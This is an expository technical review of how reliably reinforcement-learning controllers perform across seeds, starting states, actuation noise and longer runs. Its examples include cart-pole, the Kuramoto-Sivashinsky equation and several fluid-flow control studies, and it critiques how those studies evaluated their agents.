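# How reliably learned controllers perform across training runs, starting states and actuation noise

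## What a learned controller is and four ways its results can vary

A controller is a device or program that measures a system, such as a motor, an aircraft or a flow of liquid, and acts on it to bring it to a desired state. Control engineers usually derive the rule for acting from equations that describe the system. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns the rule by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts the rule to raise the score. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) treats the field as optimal control for systems whose dynamics are unknown.

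Training by trial and error involves chance, so two runs of the same program on the same task can produce one controller that works and one that fails. A finished controller can also do well on one attempt and badly on the next, or hold a system steady for ten seconds and then lose control of it.

### A pole balanced on a cart

A common teaching example is a pole hinged to a cart on a straight track. The controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* specifies a simulated version of this task. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and receives a reward of 1. Each attempt, called an episode, starts with all four state values set at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends when the pole leans more than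 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or after 500 steps. A step lasts 0.02 seconds in OCaml's *package fehu*, a reimplementation with the same parameters, so 500 steps last ten simulated seconds.

The policy is the function that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. Here it takes four numbers as input and outputs "left" or "right". In deep reinforcement learning, the function is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The policy and the cart form a feedback loop because each push changes the state, and the new state determines the next push, so the policy can correct a small error one step later or make it worse.

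A rollout is one execution of a policy from a starting state to a stopping time, and the return is the sum of the rewards it collects on the way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, a perfect cart-pole rollout earns 500. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Many algorithms discount during training even when the task does not call for it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats such a discount as an internal part of the algorithm and recommends reporting the undiscounted sum of rewards.

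### How training produces a policy

Most of the algorithms in this field train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given state, or from taking a given action there. After a step, training moves the critic's estimate toward the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the actor toward actions that the critic rates more highly. Four algorithms of this kind recur in the literature:

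- DDPG, from Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, trains an actor that outputs one definite action for each state.
- TD3, from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, adds a second critic to DDPG, trusts the lower of the two estimates and updates the actor less often.
- SAC, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trains an actor to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can.
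- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set proportion in one update.

If the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the actor shifts toward it, and the next round of training may reinforce the error. Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD3 to interrupt this loop.

Training also needs variety, because an actor that always did the same thing in the same state would never try the alternatives. Lillicrap and colleagues added random noise, called exploration noise, to the actor's output during training and removed it for testing. Their noise drifted smoothly from step to step, which makes exploration more efficient when the object has inertia. Actuation noise is random error between the action the policy commands and the action the system receives, for instance because a motor delivers slightly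 too much force. Both kinds of noise disturb the cart in the same way, but the training program generates exploration noise itself, records the action with that noise included and can switch it off. The program has no record of the error a motor adds, and that error continues after training ends.

### A controller without a seed

The classical comparison is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. It applies when the next state is a linear function of the present one:

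xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + eₜ

Here x is the state, u the action, e a random disturbance, and A and B are matrices that the engineer knows. A real pole does not obey such an equation, but close to the upright position it nearly does. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, derives the linear approximation around an upright, unstable point. The engineer also chooses a cost, the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalizes both deviation and effort. Over a long horizon the best policy is then

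uₜ = −Kxₜ

For a cart that can be pushed with any force, K is four numbers, one weight for each part of the state. Solving the Riccati equation with A, B, Q and R gives K.

LQR shows what a complete solution to the reliability problem looks like. The same four matrices always give the same K, and the resulting loop shrinks every deviation toward zero, from any starting state and for as long as it runs. As Recht explains, noise added to the state raises the cost by an amount that does not depend on the actions, so the best K stays the same. This also covers motor error. If the motor adds an error ε to the command, the system receives Bu + Bε, and Bε is just another disturbance added to the state. These guarantees depend on having the model and staying where it is accurate. Reinforcement learning requires neither condition, but it generally loses the guarantees.

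Some systems are also chaotic, meaning that two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially fast, even when nothing random acts on them. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this separation.

### The four variations

Run-to-run spread is the difference in results between agents whose training was identical except for the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. An agent here means a policy together with the training run that produced it. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to one laboratory rat and a fully configured algorithm to a subspecies of rat. They attribute differences between agents to nature, the random weights each agent starts with, and nurture, the data each agent generates by acting and then learns from. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measures spread by percentiles. When they ran PPO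 a hundred times on a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 percent of the runs failed.

Sensitivity to the starting state is a property of a single policy with fixed weights. The cart-pole simulator starts the pole within 0.05 radians (just under 3 degrees) of vertical. A start at 10 degrees is still inside the 12-degree limit, but no training episode began there. The policy may have passed through that angle during training, though probably at other speeds. So it matters whether a test draws starting states from inside or outside the range used in training.

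*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) models a control loop in which the starting state is drawn at random once per episode, while actuation noise perturbs the actuator's output at every step. The paper treats wear separately from this noise. A worn motor that always delivers 10 percent too little force is a change to the system, and its error does not average out over many steps.

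The last variation appears when a controller runs beyond its training horizon, the length of the episodes on which it trained. Suppose a cart-pole policy holds the pole perfectly but lets the cart drift at 0.2 units per second. After ten seconds the cart is 2 units from the center and the policy has earned the full score of 500. Two seconds later the cart passes the limit. A 500-step test would not distinguish this policy from one that could balance all day. Recht posed a small version of this problem by training on ten-step episodes to try to produce a controller that works for an arbitrarily long time.

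*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variability across training runs separately from variability across rollouts of a fixed policy. Starting states and actuation noise both contribute to variability across rollouts. Running the agents for longer changes the conditions, which can lower every agent's average as well as widen the spread.

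Measuring run-to-run spread requires an ensemble of agents, which is a set of agents trained separately by the same method and studied as a sample of what the method produces. Each agent controls the system alone. An ensemble in this sense is easily confused with a combined controller, which merges the outputs of several trained agents, for example by averaging their actions at every step. The return from averaging ten agents' actions can be higher or lower than the average of the returns the agents earn separately.

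### Splitting the variance

A simple identity separates the spread between agents from the spread within them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The distance of any one return from the overall mean is the distance of that agent's own mean from the overall mean, plus the distance of the return from the agent's own mean. After squaring and averaging, the cross term drops out, because the deviations within each agent average to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

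total variance = variance of the agents' means + mean of the variances within agents

Take ten agents. Eight average a return of 900 and two average 200, and each agent's rollouts have a standard deviation of 20. The overall mean is 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 200 = 760. The good agents lie 140 above it and the bad ones 560 below, so the variance between agents is 0.8 × 140² + 0.2 × 560² = 78,400, a standard deviation of 280. The variance within agents is 20², or 400. The total is 78,800, and the differences between agents account for 99.5 percent of it. (This treats the ten as the whole population. As a sample of everything the algorithm might produce, they would give an estimate of 295 instead of 280.)

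No agent averages close to 760. The nearest ones average 900, which is seven rollout standard deviations away. Running one agent a thousand times would give its mean to within a point or so, but no information about the other nine. Only more training runs can reveal that one agent in five is bad, and a few may not be enough, because at that failure rate three runs will all succeed about half the time. Patterson and colleagues found the same problem with DQN, an algorithm for tasks with a fixed list of actions. On one simple task, about 5 percent of its runs did very badly, and a batch of ten had roughly a 60 percent chance of including none of them.

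Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained a simulated walker from camera images and found a mean score of 769 with a standard deviation of 350 over ten seeds. Most of the variance came from runs that never learned to walk. The error from testing each agent on a limited number of episodes was small by comparison.

Ten agents that all average 760, each with a rollout standard deviation of 281, would also have the same overall mean and practically the same total variance, but all the variation would be between rollouts of the same agent. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) illustrates this kind of variation with an imaginary robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs on the remaining days. Training more robots like it and picking one would not help, because every copy would burn the eggs just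 as often.

### One agent or the whole algorithm

A researcher comparing algorithms wants to know what each tends to produce, and can reasonably report the mean over many agents with its uncertainty. With more runs, that uncertainty shrinks. In the worked example, the standard error of the mean falls from about 89 with ten agents to about 9 with a thousand, but the share of bad agents stays at one in five. Tanaka and Mahmood object to the common practice of presenting intervals for the mean as if they described variation between runs.

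Someone who deploys a controller gets only one agent, and none of these agents scores the average of 760. The interquartile mean, a common robust statistic, is even more misleading here. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs, so it would exclude both failures and give 900. Chan and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure of risk, the average over the worst outcomes, which is 200 for the worst fifth of these agents. In their comparisons, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

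If most of the variance lies between agents, and testing is easy, the deployer can train ten, test each and keep a good one. This fails when the learning takes place on the real machine, where every bad run can do harm. The selection is also only as good as the test. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers usually train policies in largely deterministic simulators and judge them by their training performance. An agent chosen that way has not been tested on unfamiliar starting states, motor noise or longer runs.

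## Controlling a chaotic equation with ten independently trained agents

In *Symmetry reduction for deep reinforcement learning active control of chaotic spatiotemporal dynamics*, Zeng and Graham (2021) trained ten agents by each of three methods to control a chaotic equation, and compared their training returns. They also ran trained policies from a hundred starting states, for two and a half times the training horizon, with and without noise on the sensors and actuators. Only the comparison of training returns uses the ten agents.

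### The equation and its four jets

The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation describes unstable flame fronts and thin films of flowing liquid, among other things. Researchers often use it as a cheap stand-in for turbulence. It gives the rate of change of a velocity u at every point x along a line:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ + f(x, t)

Here f is the push the controller applies. The line is 22 units long and its ends join, so a wave that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

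The instability comes from the growth of long waves. For a small sine wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength), the second-derivative term causes growth at the rate k² and the fourth-derivative term causes decay at the rate k⁴, so the wave grows when k is below 1. Only waves that fit the loop a whole number of times can exist. At length 22, the waves with one, two and three crests grow, at rates of about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.20 per time unit, and all shorter waves decay. The term u ∂u/∂x transfers energy from the growing waves to the decaying ones, so u stays bounded but never settles.

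Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, report a Lyapunov time of about 25 time units for almost the same length. The Lyapunov time is how long a small difference between two trajectories takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, and 25 time units corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of 0.04. At this rate, a tiny difference would grow about 22,000-fold over 250 time units.

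Four evenly spaced jets act on the loop, and each raises or lowers u in a narrow region around itself. Zeng and Graham took the jets and the numerical solver from *Control of chaotic systems by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Bucci, Semeraro and colleagues steered the equation from one known steady state to another. The policy receives u at 64 grid points, sets the strength of each jet and holds it for 0.25 time units.

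Zeng and Graham did not give their agents a target state. The reward is −(D + P), averaged over the 0.25 time units, where

D = ⟨(∂²u/∂x²)²⟩ and P = ⟨(∂u/∂x)²⟩ + ⟨uf⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over the loop. D is the rate at which the system dissipates energy, and P is the power that drives the system and the jets. Multiplying the equation by u and averaging gives

d/dt ⟨u²/2⟩ = P − D

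So D and P are equal in any steady state and on average over a long run, which means an agent cannot lower one for long without lowering the other.

Each agent trained with DDPG for 4,000 episodes of 100 time units, or 1.6 million actions. Every episode began at a random point on the chaotic attractor, the set of states that the uncontrolled equation keeps visiting. The gaps between Zeng and Graham's three methods might differ in size under other algorithms, such as TD3 and SAC, which were already available in 2021. Any ordinary network would face the symmetry problem that the paper addresses.

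### Eight versions of every state

If u is a solution of the equation, then so is u shifted any distance along the loop, and so is its reflection with the sign reversed, −u(−x, t). The jets are fixed, so only shifts by multiples of a quarter of the loop move jet positions onto jet positions. These four shifts, each with or without the reflection, give eight equivalent versions of every state.

The correct actions are equivalent too. When the pattern moves a quarter of the way round, the correct jet strengths move along by one jet. When the pattern is reflected about the first jet, the strengths of the second and fourth jets swap, and all four strengths change sign.

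An ordinary network has no such built-in rule. What it learns about one version of a state need not carry over to the other seven, so it has to learn the same policy eight times, and the critic has to learn separately for each version that equivalent choices have equal value. Zeng and Graham tested this with two starting states that differed by a half-loop shift and a reflection. Under a policy that respected the symmetry, the two trajectories would have differed only by that same shift and reflection, but the plain agent's trajectories differed in other ways too.

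Their remedy, symmetry reduction, puts a fixed calculation before and after the network:

1. Find the phase of the longest wave in u, which tells where it sits on the loop. Round the phase up to the next quarter turn and shift the whole state by that amount. The longest wave now always lies in the same quarter. The shift is a whole number of jet spacings, so the pattern keeps its position relative to the jets.
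2. Check the sign of one coefficient of the two-crest wave. If it is negative, reflect the state.
3. Give the result to the actor, which returns four jet strengths.
4. Undo the changes on the strengths. Reflect them if step 2 reflected the state, then move them back round the loop by as many jets as step 1 shifted it.

The training memory stores states and actions in their reduced form, so the critic also works with one version of each state instead of eight. The eight versions of a starting state now lead to equivalent trajectories under every agent. This follows from the calculation, so it needs no statistical test.

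Zeng and Graham tried a simpler approach with a third group of agents, leaving the network unchanged and adding shifted and reflected copies of the recorded experience to its training data. These agents learned faster than the plain ones at first, but finished with about the same return and still failed the test with two equivalent starting states. Training on the copies makes the network more likely to respect the symmetry but doesn't guarantee it, and in a chaotic system even a small difference between two actions soon makes the trajectories diverge widely.

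Zeng and Graham also argue that a network holding eight copies of a policy has less capacity left to make the policy good. They may be right, but they mention that larger hidden layers made little difference to performance, which counts somewhat against their argument.

Symmetry reduction relies on exact symmetry, but a real apparatus would have slightly uneven jets or walls. Peitz, Stenner and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Control of Partial Differential Equations Using Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, tested a small violation on a different design. They placed eight jets on the same loop and controlled each with a copy of one very small policy that reads a single local sensor. Control got only slightly worse when they added a weak, fixed cosine force that favors certain positions. (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026), in *HypEMBER*, use the same force at up to twelve times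 that strength.) The small policy also transferred without retraining from a loop of length 200 with 80 jets to one of length 500 with 200 jets.

### The steady state that the agent found

The flow stayed chaotic under the plain and augmented agents, but the symmetry-reduced agent brought it to a steady state. In the example Zeng and Graham show, the jets varied irregularly for about 80 time units and then became almost constant, while u stopped changing.

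To identify this state, they reduced the constant part of the jet forcing to zero in small steps, solving for the steady state at each step. The chain of solutions ended at E1, a steady state of the uncontrolled equation already in the literature. Apart from u = 0, E1 has the lowest dissipation of any known steady state. The jets smooth its peaks and lower the dissipation further.

Both E1 and its forced version are unstable. If the jets only held their average strengths, even the smallest disturbance would grow until the flow was chaotic again. The agent prevents this with corrections several orders of magnitude smaller than the constant forcing, much as small pushes on a cart keep a pole upright.

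Zeng and Graham tried to hold the system at u = 0, which would seem a better target because D and P are both zero there. They used LQR, with matrices A and B from the linear approximation around u = 0. The controller failed, even with jets ten times as strong as the agent's. A standard rank test on A and B showed that no linear controller with these four jets could have succeeded.

In the linear approximation, the jets cannot affect one of the growing waves, sin(4πx/22), which doubles about every three time units. This wave has two crests and passes through zero at x = 0, 5.5, 11 and 16.5, exactly where the jets are centered. Each jet pushes equally hard on both sides of its center, where the wave has opposite signs, so its effects on the wave cancel. Zeng and Graham connect the failure to earlier theory showing that evenly spaced actuators can be a handicap in systems with these symmetries.

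LQR kept the system at the forced version of E1 after a small disturbance. It had to be given that state in advance, and Zeng and Graham could supply it only because the agent had found it. They also started the LQR test at the target state, so the test does not show whether LQR could reach that state from the chaotic attractor, as the agent did. A learned policy could be used to find the state and a conventional controller to keep the system there.

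Zeng and Graham do not report how many of their ten symmetry-reduced agents found this state. *Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos with reduced-order neural ODE-based models* (Zeng, Linot and Graham, 2022) provides some evidence that the result did not depend on one lucky seed. They fitted a 12-variable model of the equation to 40,000 transitions recorded under random jet activity, then trained an agent inside that model. On the true equation, that agent also settled on the forced version of E1.

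They repeated the exercise with a linear model fitted to the same data. During training, the agent earned excellent rewards in that model by exploiting behavior that the true equation does not have. On the true equation, it did worse than no control.

### Which results come from ten agents and which from one

Zeng and Graham's tests differ in how many agents they used and in what varied from one result to the next.

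| Test | Agents per method | What varied | Result for symmetry reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return during training | 10 | Seed, starting state, exploration noise | Higher return in fewer episodes, with lower variance |
| 100 starting states, 250 time units | 1 | Starting state | Lower average D + P, with a narrower spread |
| The same, with noise on sensors and jets | 1 | Starting state, both kinds of noise | Little change |
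| Loop of length 21 or 23 | 1 | The system itself | Steady states with low dissipation |

Only the training returns give any information about run-to-run spread. The average over ten agents was clearly higher with symmetry reduction, which is reasonable evidence that the method helps DDPG in general and not just one lucky agent. The variance is harder to interpret. Zeng and Graham plot it for the last 1,000 episodes and take its low value as a sign of robustness, because every episode had a different starting state and different exploration noise. But the agents also had different seeds, and a single figure for the variance cannot separate the effects of seed, starting state and noise.

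Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plain agents' average returns have a standard deviation of 10, and that each agent's returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 50. By the law of total variance, the total variance is 100 + 2,500 = 2,600. If symmetry reduction cuts the second standard deviation to 10 and leaves the first unchanged, the total variance falls thirteenfold, to 200, even though the agents differ from one another as much as before. Something like this is quite plausible here, because an agent that always reaches the same steady state will have similar returns from one episode to the next.

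The test with a hundred starting states used only one agent per method, and Zeng and Graham do not say how they chose it. The test therefore supports only the claim that this symmetry-reduced agent controls the equation far better than the particular plain and augmented agents it was compared with. The starting states were also new draws from the attractor on which training episodes began, so they tested the agents across their training range but not outside it.

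Zeng and Graham computed the mean and standard deviation of D + P over the hundred trajectories at each moment. In a chaotic flow D + P keeps fluctuating, and the trajectories fluctuate out of step with each other, so the standard deviation would be large even if every starting state led to the same long-run average. The wide band around the plain agent therefore does not show that some starting states suit it better than others. Testing that would require averaging each trajectory over time and comparing the averages. The narrow band around the symmetry-reduced agent is easier to interpret, since it can only arise if the trajectories have come close to the same low value.

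This agent handled the extra running time easily. Once the flow is close to a steady state, the policy receives almost the same input at every step, and there is no gradual buildup like a cart's slow drift toward the end of its track.

A longer test can also reveal successes that a shorter one would miss. Zeng and colleagues trained their 2022 agent on episodes of 100 time units, then ran it from 15 unfamiliar starting states. It reached the low-dissipation state within about 150 time units from 14 of them and took about 200 from the other. A test limited to 100 time units would have ended before at least the slowest run reached that state.

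Zeng and Graham tested the trained policies with Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to both the measurements and the jets. In the 2022 paper, jet strengths run from −1 to 1. If the same range applied in 2021, the standard deviation of the jet noise was a tenth of full strength. All three policies did about as well as without noise, and the symmetry-reduced one still performed best. Zeng and Graham applied both kinds of noise together and at only one level, so the test cannot show how much each affects performance or at what level control breaks down.

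Zeng and Graham changed the loop length by about 4.5 percent in each direction. They spaced the jets evenly on each new loop, kept the jets' width and strength the same, and did not train the agent further. At both lengths, the agent brought the example trajectory to a steady state that they could trace back to E1. The average jet forcing differed clearly from that at length 22, so the policy was not just repeating a memorized forcing pattern.

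Running each method's ten agents from the same hundred starting states, with learning and exploration noise switched off, would have separated the effect of the seed from other sources of variation. The spread between the agents' averages would then be the run-to-run spread, and the spread within each agent's results would be due to the starting state. At 250 time units per run, the test would have taken 250,000 time units of simulation for each method, about 6 percent of the four million used to train the ten agents.

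### Noisy and incomplete measurements

Zeng and Graham's policy needs the value of u at all 64 grid points, because the first step of symmetry reduction depends on the whole pattern. A real flow would have only a few imperfect sensors. Ozan and colleagues returned to the equation in 2025 to address this problem. They kept DDPG for its simplicity, but used eight jets and a reward for bringing u to zero while keeping the jets weak.

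Their returns are therefore not comparable with those of 2021, and the task is fundamentally different. The four additional jets sit on the crests and troughs of the two-crest wave that the original four could not influence, so u = 0 becomes a realistic target, and may be an easy one when the sensors are good. Peitz and colleagues, who also used eight jets and aimed for zero, concede that a hand-tuned controller that just opposes the flow could do almost as well as their learned policy.

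Ozan and colleagues first measured how well plain DDPG performs with few or noisy sensors, using five training runs per setting. With noise-free readings, it failed to stabilize the flow when it had fewer than eight sensors. With all 64 sensors, it still stabilized the flow at 5 percent noise. At 10 percent and above, the critic's error grew uncontrollably and learning failed.

The apparent contradiction with the 2021 result, in which noise hardly mattered, is probably due more to when the noise was added than to how it was measured. Zeng and Graham added noise to policies that had trained without it, while Ozan and colleagues trained with the noise present. The critic learns by comparing its estimates for successive states, and noisy states distort both estimates. A trained policy may therefore tolerate noise that would have prevented the agent from learning that policy. The two papers also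 measure noise on different scales, since Ozan and colleagues define it as a share of the largest current reading.

Their remedy is data assimilation, which combines a model's forecast with incoming measurements to estimate the full state. They use a method called the ensemble Kalman filter, with 50 copies of an approximate model. The copies are 50 guesses about the current state of one system, and a single agent acts on their average. The procedure repeats four steps:

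1. Apply the current jet strengths to every copy and let the model carry it forward.
2. When sensor readings arrive, compare them with the readings that each copy predicts.
3. Correct each copy in proportion to the difference.
4. Average the copies and give the result to the actor as if it were the true state.

The correction in the third step is

new estimate = forecast + K × (reading − predicted reading)

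For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, K = p/(p + r), where p is the variance among the copies and r is the variance of the sensor noise. K is close to 1 when the copies differ widely, so the estimate follows the sensor, and small when the sensor is noisy, so the estimate stays near the forecast. With several sensors, K is a matrix that also uses the correlations among the copies, so a reading at one point can correct the estimate at a point without a sensor. Readings arrived every half time unit, during which the chaos enlarges an error by only about 2 percent on average.

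With this estimator and only three sensors, the agent earned returns at 10 percent noise comparable to those of plain DDPG with 64 perfect sensors. The result held for two quite different models. One was the equation itself at a coarser resolution, with 16 waves instead of 64. The other was an echo state network, a recurrent neural network in which training adjusts only the output layer. Ozan and colleagues fitted the network to complete, noise-free states from simulations with random jet activity, so this version still requires good data beforehand, from a simulator or a well-equipped laboratory.

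Ozan and colleagues needed more sensors and jets on longer loops, with nine jets at length 28, twelve at length 36 and twenty-one at length 63. The increase from eight jets to nine fits the argument about the two-crest wave, because at length 28 the four-crest wave also grows, and one version of it is zero at all eight evenly spaced jets.

A policy can also make up for missing sensors without a model of the equation by remembering earlier readings. *CHAROT* (Weissenbacher et al.) adds an attention-based memory to the agent and reports a 150 percent improvement over a memoryless controller in its most chaotic case. A policy trained for one arrangement of sensors usually needs retraining for another. To address this, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (Akhare, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy on recorded data and gives it the sensor positions as an additional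 input.

The evidence for data assimilation is structured much like the 2021 evidence. The training curves show means and standard deviations over five runs, while the final evaluation runs a trained agent for 20 episodes, using the weights that scored best in earlier evaluations. Each episode includes about 50 time units of control, a fifth of the time in Zeng and Graham's long test. The noise affects only the sensors, and in every experiment the model copies receive exactly the jet strengths that act on the true system. With actuation noise, the jet strengths would differ between the two, and the forecasts would develop errors between readings. Ozan and colleagues did not test how much of that error the filter could correct.

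## Learned flow controllers on starting states they were not trained on

In a fluid simulation, a starting state is a complete velocity field, and many studies of flow control have used only one. Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, cite five studies that began every training episode from the same state, and two that tested policies on the starting states used in training. If the simulator is deterministic and always starts from the same state, a fixed list of actions can score as well as a policy that responds to the flow. Their benchmark, FluidGym, therefore provides ten starting states each for training, validation and testing, and randomly perturbs them at the start of each episode.

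### Turbulence between two sliding walls

Plane Couette flow is the flow between two parallel walls that slide in opposite directions. It can be laminar, with the fluid moving in smooth layers, or turbulent, with much higher drag. The turbulence sustains itself through a cycle in which slow streaks rise from the wall, become wavy and break up into rolls that lift new streaks.

In *Turbulence control in plane Couette flow using low-dimensional neural ODE-based models*, Linot, Zeng and Graham (2023) tried to break this cycle in a box just large enough to sustain it. The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects, was 400. Two slot jets ran along one wall. One sucked in exactly as much fluid as the other blew out, so the policy could set both with a single number, which it chose every five time units. The reward penalized drag and strong jets.

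The full simulation has about 100,000 variables, too many for cheap training, so they trained the agent in a learned model:

1. Run the full simulation from 500 starting states for 300 time units each, with random jet activity.
2. Compress every recorded flow field to 25 numbers, using an autoencoder, a network trained to shrink data and rebuild it.
3. Train a second network to predict how fast those 25 numbers change, given their current values and the jet strength.
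4. Train a SAC agent in this model for 10,000 episodes of 300 time units.
5. Run the trained policy in the full simulation, compressing each flow field before the policy receives it.

The model followed the true flow for only about 50 time units, roughly one Lyapunov time. After that, its turbulence was still realistic but no longer matched the full simulation. The model was nevertheless good enough for training. Linot and colleagues tested one agent from 25 unseen turbulent states for 900 time units, three times the training horizon, and 21 of the 25 trajectories became laminar. An agent trained directly on the full simulation succeeded from 23. When the first agent had only friction measurements at one wall, it succeeded from 20. With one agent of each kind and 25 states, these counts are too close to rank the methods. A few of the uncontrolled trajectories also became laminar, so the agent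 may not have caused all 21 successes.

The conventional alternative is opposition control, which moves fluid at the wall in the opposite direction to the flow measured a short distance away. In published results for the same box, the probability that the flow was still turbulent after 900 time units fell from 0.77 to 0.72, 0.69 and 0.42 as the gain (the strength of the response) rose from 0.1 to 1. With the learned policy, the flow was still turbulent in 4 of 25 cases, or 0.16. The 95 percent binomial interval, about 0.05 to 0.36, is below opposition control's best result of 0.42, even though opposition control acted on every point of both walls. The interval accounts for variation between starting states but not between training runs.

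In about half of the successful trials, the agent created two slow streaks side by side. Such narrow streaks cannot sustain themselves in this box. When Linot and colleagues started a simulation from such a state without any control, the flow still became laminar. The agent therefore only has to bring the flow to such a state, whereas in the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation the agent had to keep correcting an unstable state. A longer test of the Couette agent could therefore turn some failures into successes, but would be unlikely to turn successes into failures.

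### Convection above a heated floor

Straat, Markmann and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Robustness of Control of Chaotic Convective Flows*, studied how to control fluid between a warm floor and a cold ceiling. Hot fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, forming rotating cells. The Rayleigh number, Ra, measures how strongly the heating drives this motion, and the flow becomes chaotic as Ra increases. The policy sets the temperatures of 12 heaters in the floor to lower the Nusselt number, the ratio of heat carried by the moving fluid to heat conducted through it. The heaters' average temperature is fixed, so the policy can't just turn the heating down.

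Each value of Ra had 37 starting states, made by adding small random disturbances to motionless fluid and letting cells form. The agent trained with PPO on 20 of these. During training, the current policy was repeatedly tested on five others, and the version that scored best was saved. The final test ran one episode from each of the remaining 12. The saved version's score on the five validation states is biased upward because it was the best of many. The 12 test states were not used to choose that version, so they give a fair estimate of that agent's performance.

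These 12 states may not differ much from one another, because the left and right edges of the domain join and the random disturbances mostly determine where along the floor the cells form. In the calmer flows, the test therefore mostly measures how well agents handle new cell positions. Even this was difficult for agents rewarded only for a low Nusselt number, which tended to overfit to the 20 training states.

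Straat and colleagues got better results by adding knowledge of the flow to the reward. When the usual two cells merge into one, the flow carries less heat and becomes steadier. Their domain-informed reward is

r = (1 − α)(1 − Nu/Nu₀) + α(1 − d/π)

Nu is the current Nusselt number, Nu₀ its average without control, and d the distance between the cells, which is at most π in a domain of length 2π. With α = 0.25, a quarter of the weight goes to bringing the cells together. An agent without this term could in principle learn to merge the cells, but above Ra = 10⁴ it almost never did. It instead heated the fluid between the cells, which lowers the Nusselt number less.

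With the extra reward term, the agents merged the cells in every test episode at Ra = 10⁴ and 10⁵. The flow became steady, even at 10⁵, where it is chaotic without control. At higher Ra, the results were similar with and without the term. The agents reduced the Nusselt number by up to 33 percent in laminar flow and by about 10 percent in chaotic flow. A conventional controller that responded to the vertical velocity and its rate of change did well only at Ra = 10⁴.

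Straat and colleagues also ran the agent trained at 10⁵ on weaker and stronger convection, without further training. At 10⁴ it again produced a steady flow. At 10⁶ it did better than the agent trained at 10⁶. They suggest that a good strategy is easier to learn in a less chaotic flow and then carries over to a more chaotic one. This is plausible, but a lucky seed at 10⁵ or an unlucky one at 10⁶ could also have produced the result. The error bars don't rule this out, because they show the spread over the 12 test states, not over training runs.

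Changing Ra changes the system itself, not just its starting state. In *Hypersonic Flow Control*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) tested a similar change on a simulated engine intake at Mach 5. Their controller, trained with 40 percent of the exit blocked, also kept the intake stable with 30 and 50 percent blocked.

### Three training runs on a rotating cylinder

A cylinder in a stream sheds vortices from alternate sides, which makes the lift on it oscillate. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, controlled the flow by rotating the cylinder. They added 0.2 times the size of the lift to the drag, then measured the percentage reduction in this sum relative to an uncontrolled run from the same starting state. This pairing removes most of the variation caused by differences in drag between starting states.

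As a baseline, they trained three PPO agents with different seeds for 32,768 control steps each. They tested every agent from four unseen starting states for 300 steps, and did so at three points during training:

| Seed | After 8,192 steps | After 16,384 steps | After 32,768 steps | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.11% | 2.29% | 2.83% | 3.11% |
| 1 | 0.82% | 0.97% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
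| 2 | 1.53% | −5.19% | −4.30% | 1.53% |
| Mean | 1.82% | −0.64% | 0.21% | 2.24% |

The third agent ended up worse than no control. Choosing each agent's best checkpoint, or saved version, raises the mean from 0.21 to 2.24 percent. Some of that gain may be real, since the third agent clearly deteriorated and an earlier version would have been better. But every score is an estimate from four rollouts, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high by chance. If three checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the best score would on average be 0.85 standard errors too high. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain is luck, because the same rollouts were used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Straat and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing on five states and scoring on twelve others.

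Reporting each agent's best checkpoint instead of its final version also understates the spread between training runs. The standard deviation across the three agents is 3.9 percentage points for the final versions and 0.8 for the best checkpoints, so PPO looks almost five times as consistent. At a Reynolds number of 200, the choice also changes which method ranks higher. PPO's final versions averaged 3.93 percent and its best checkpoints 7.63 percent, while a simple control law developed by Kong and Fresca scored 4.34 percent.

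That control law rotates the cylinder back and forth in time with the vortices. The timing comes from measuring how small changes in the rotation affect drag and lift. At the original Reynolds number of 100, the law achieved a mean reduction of 3.83 percent over eight starting states, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Its lead of 3.62 percentage points over PPO is not decisive, despite its size.

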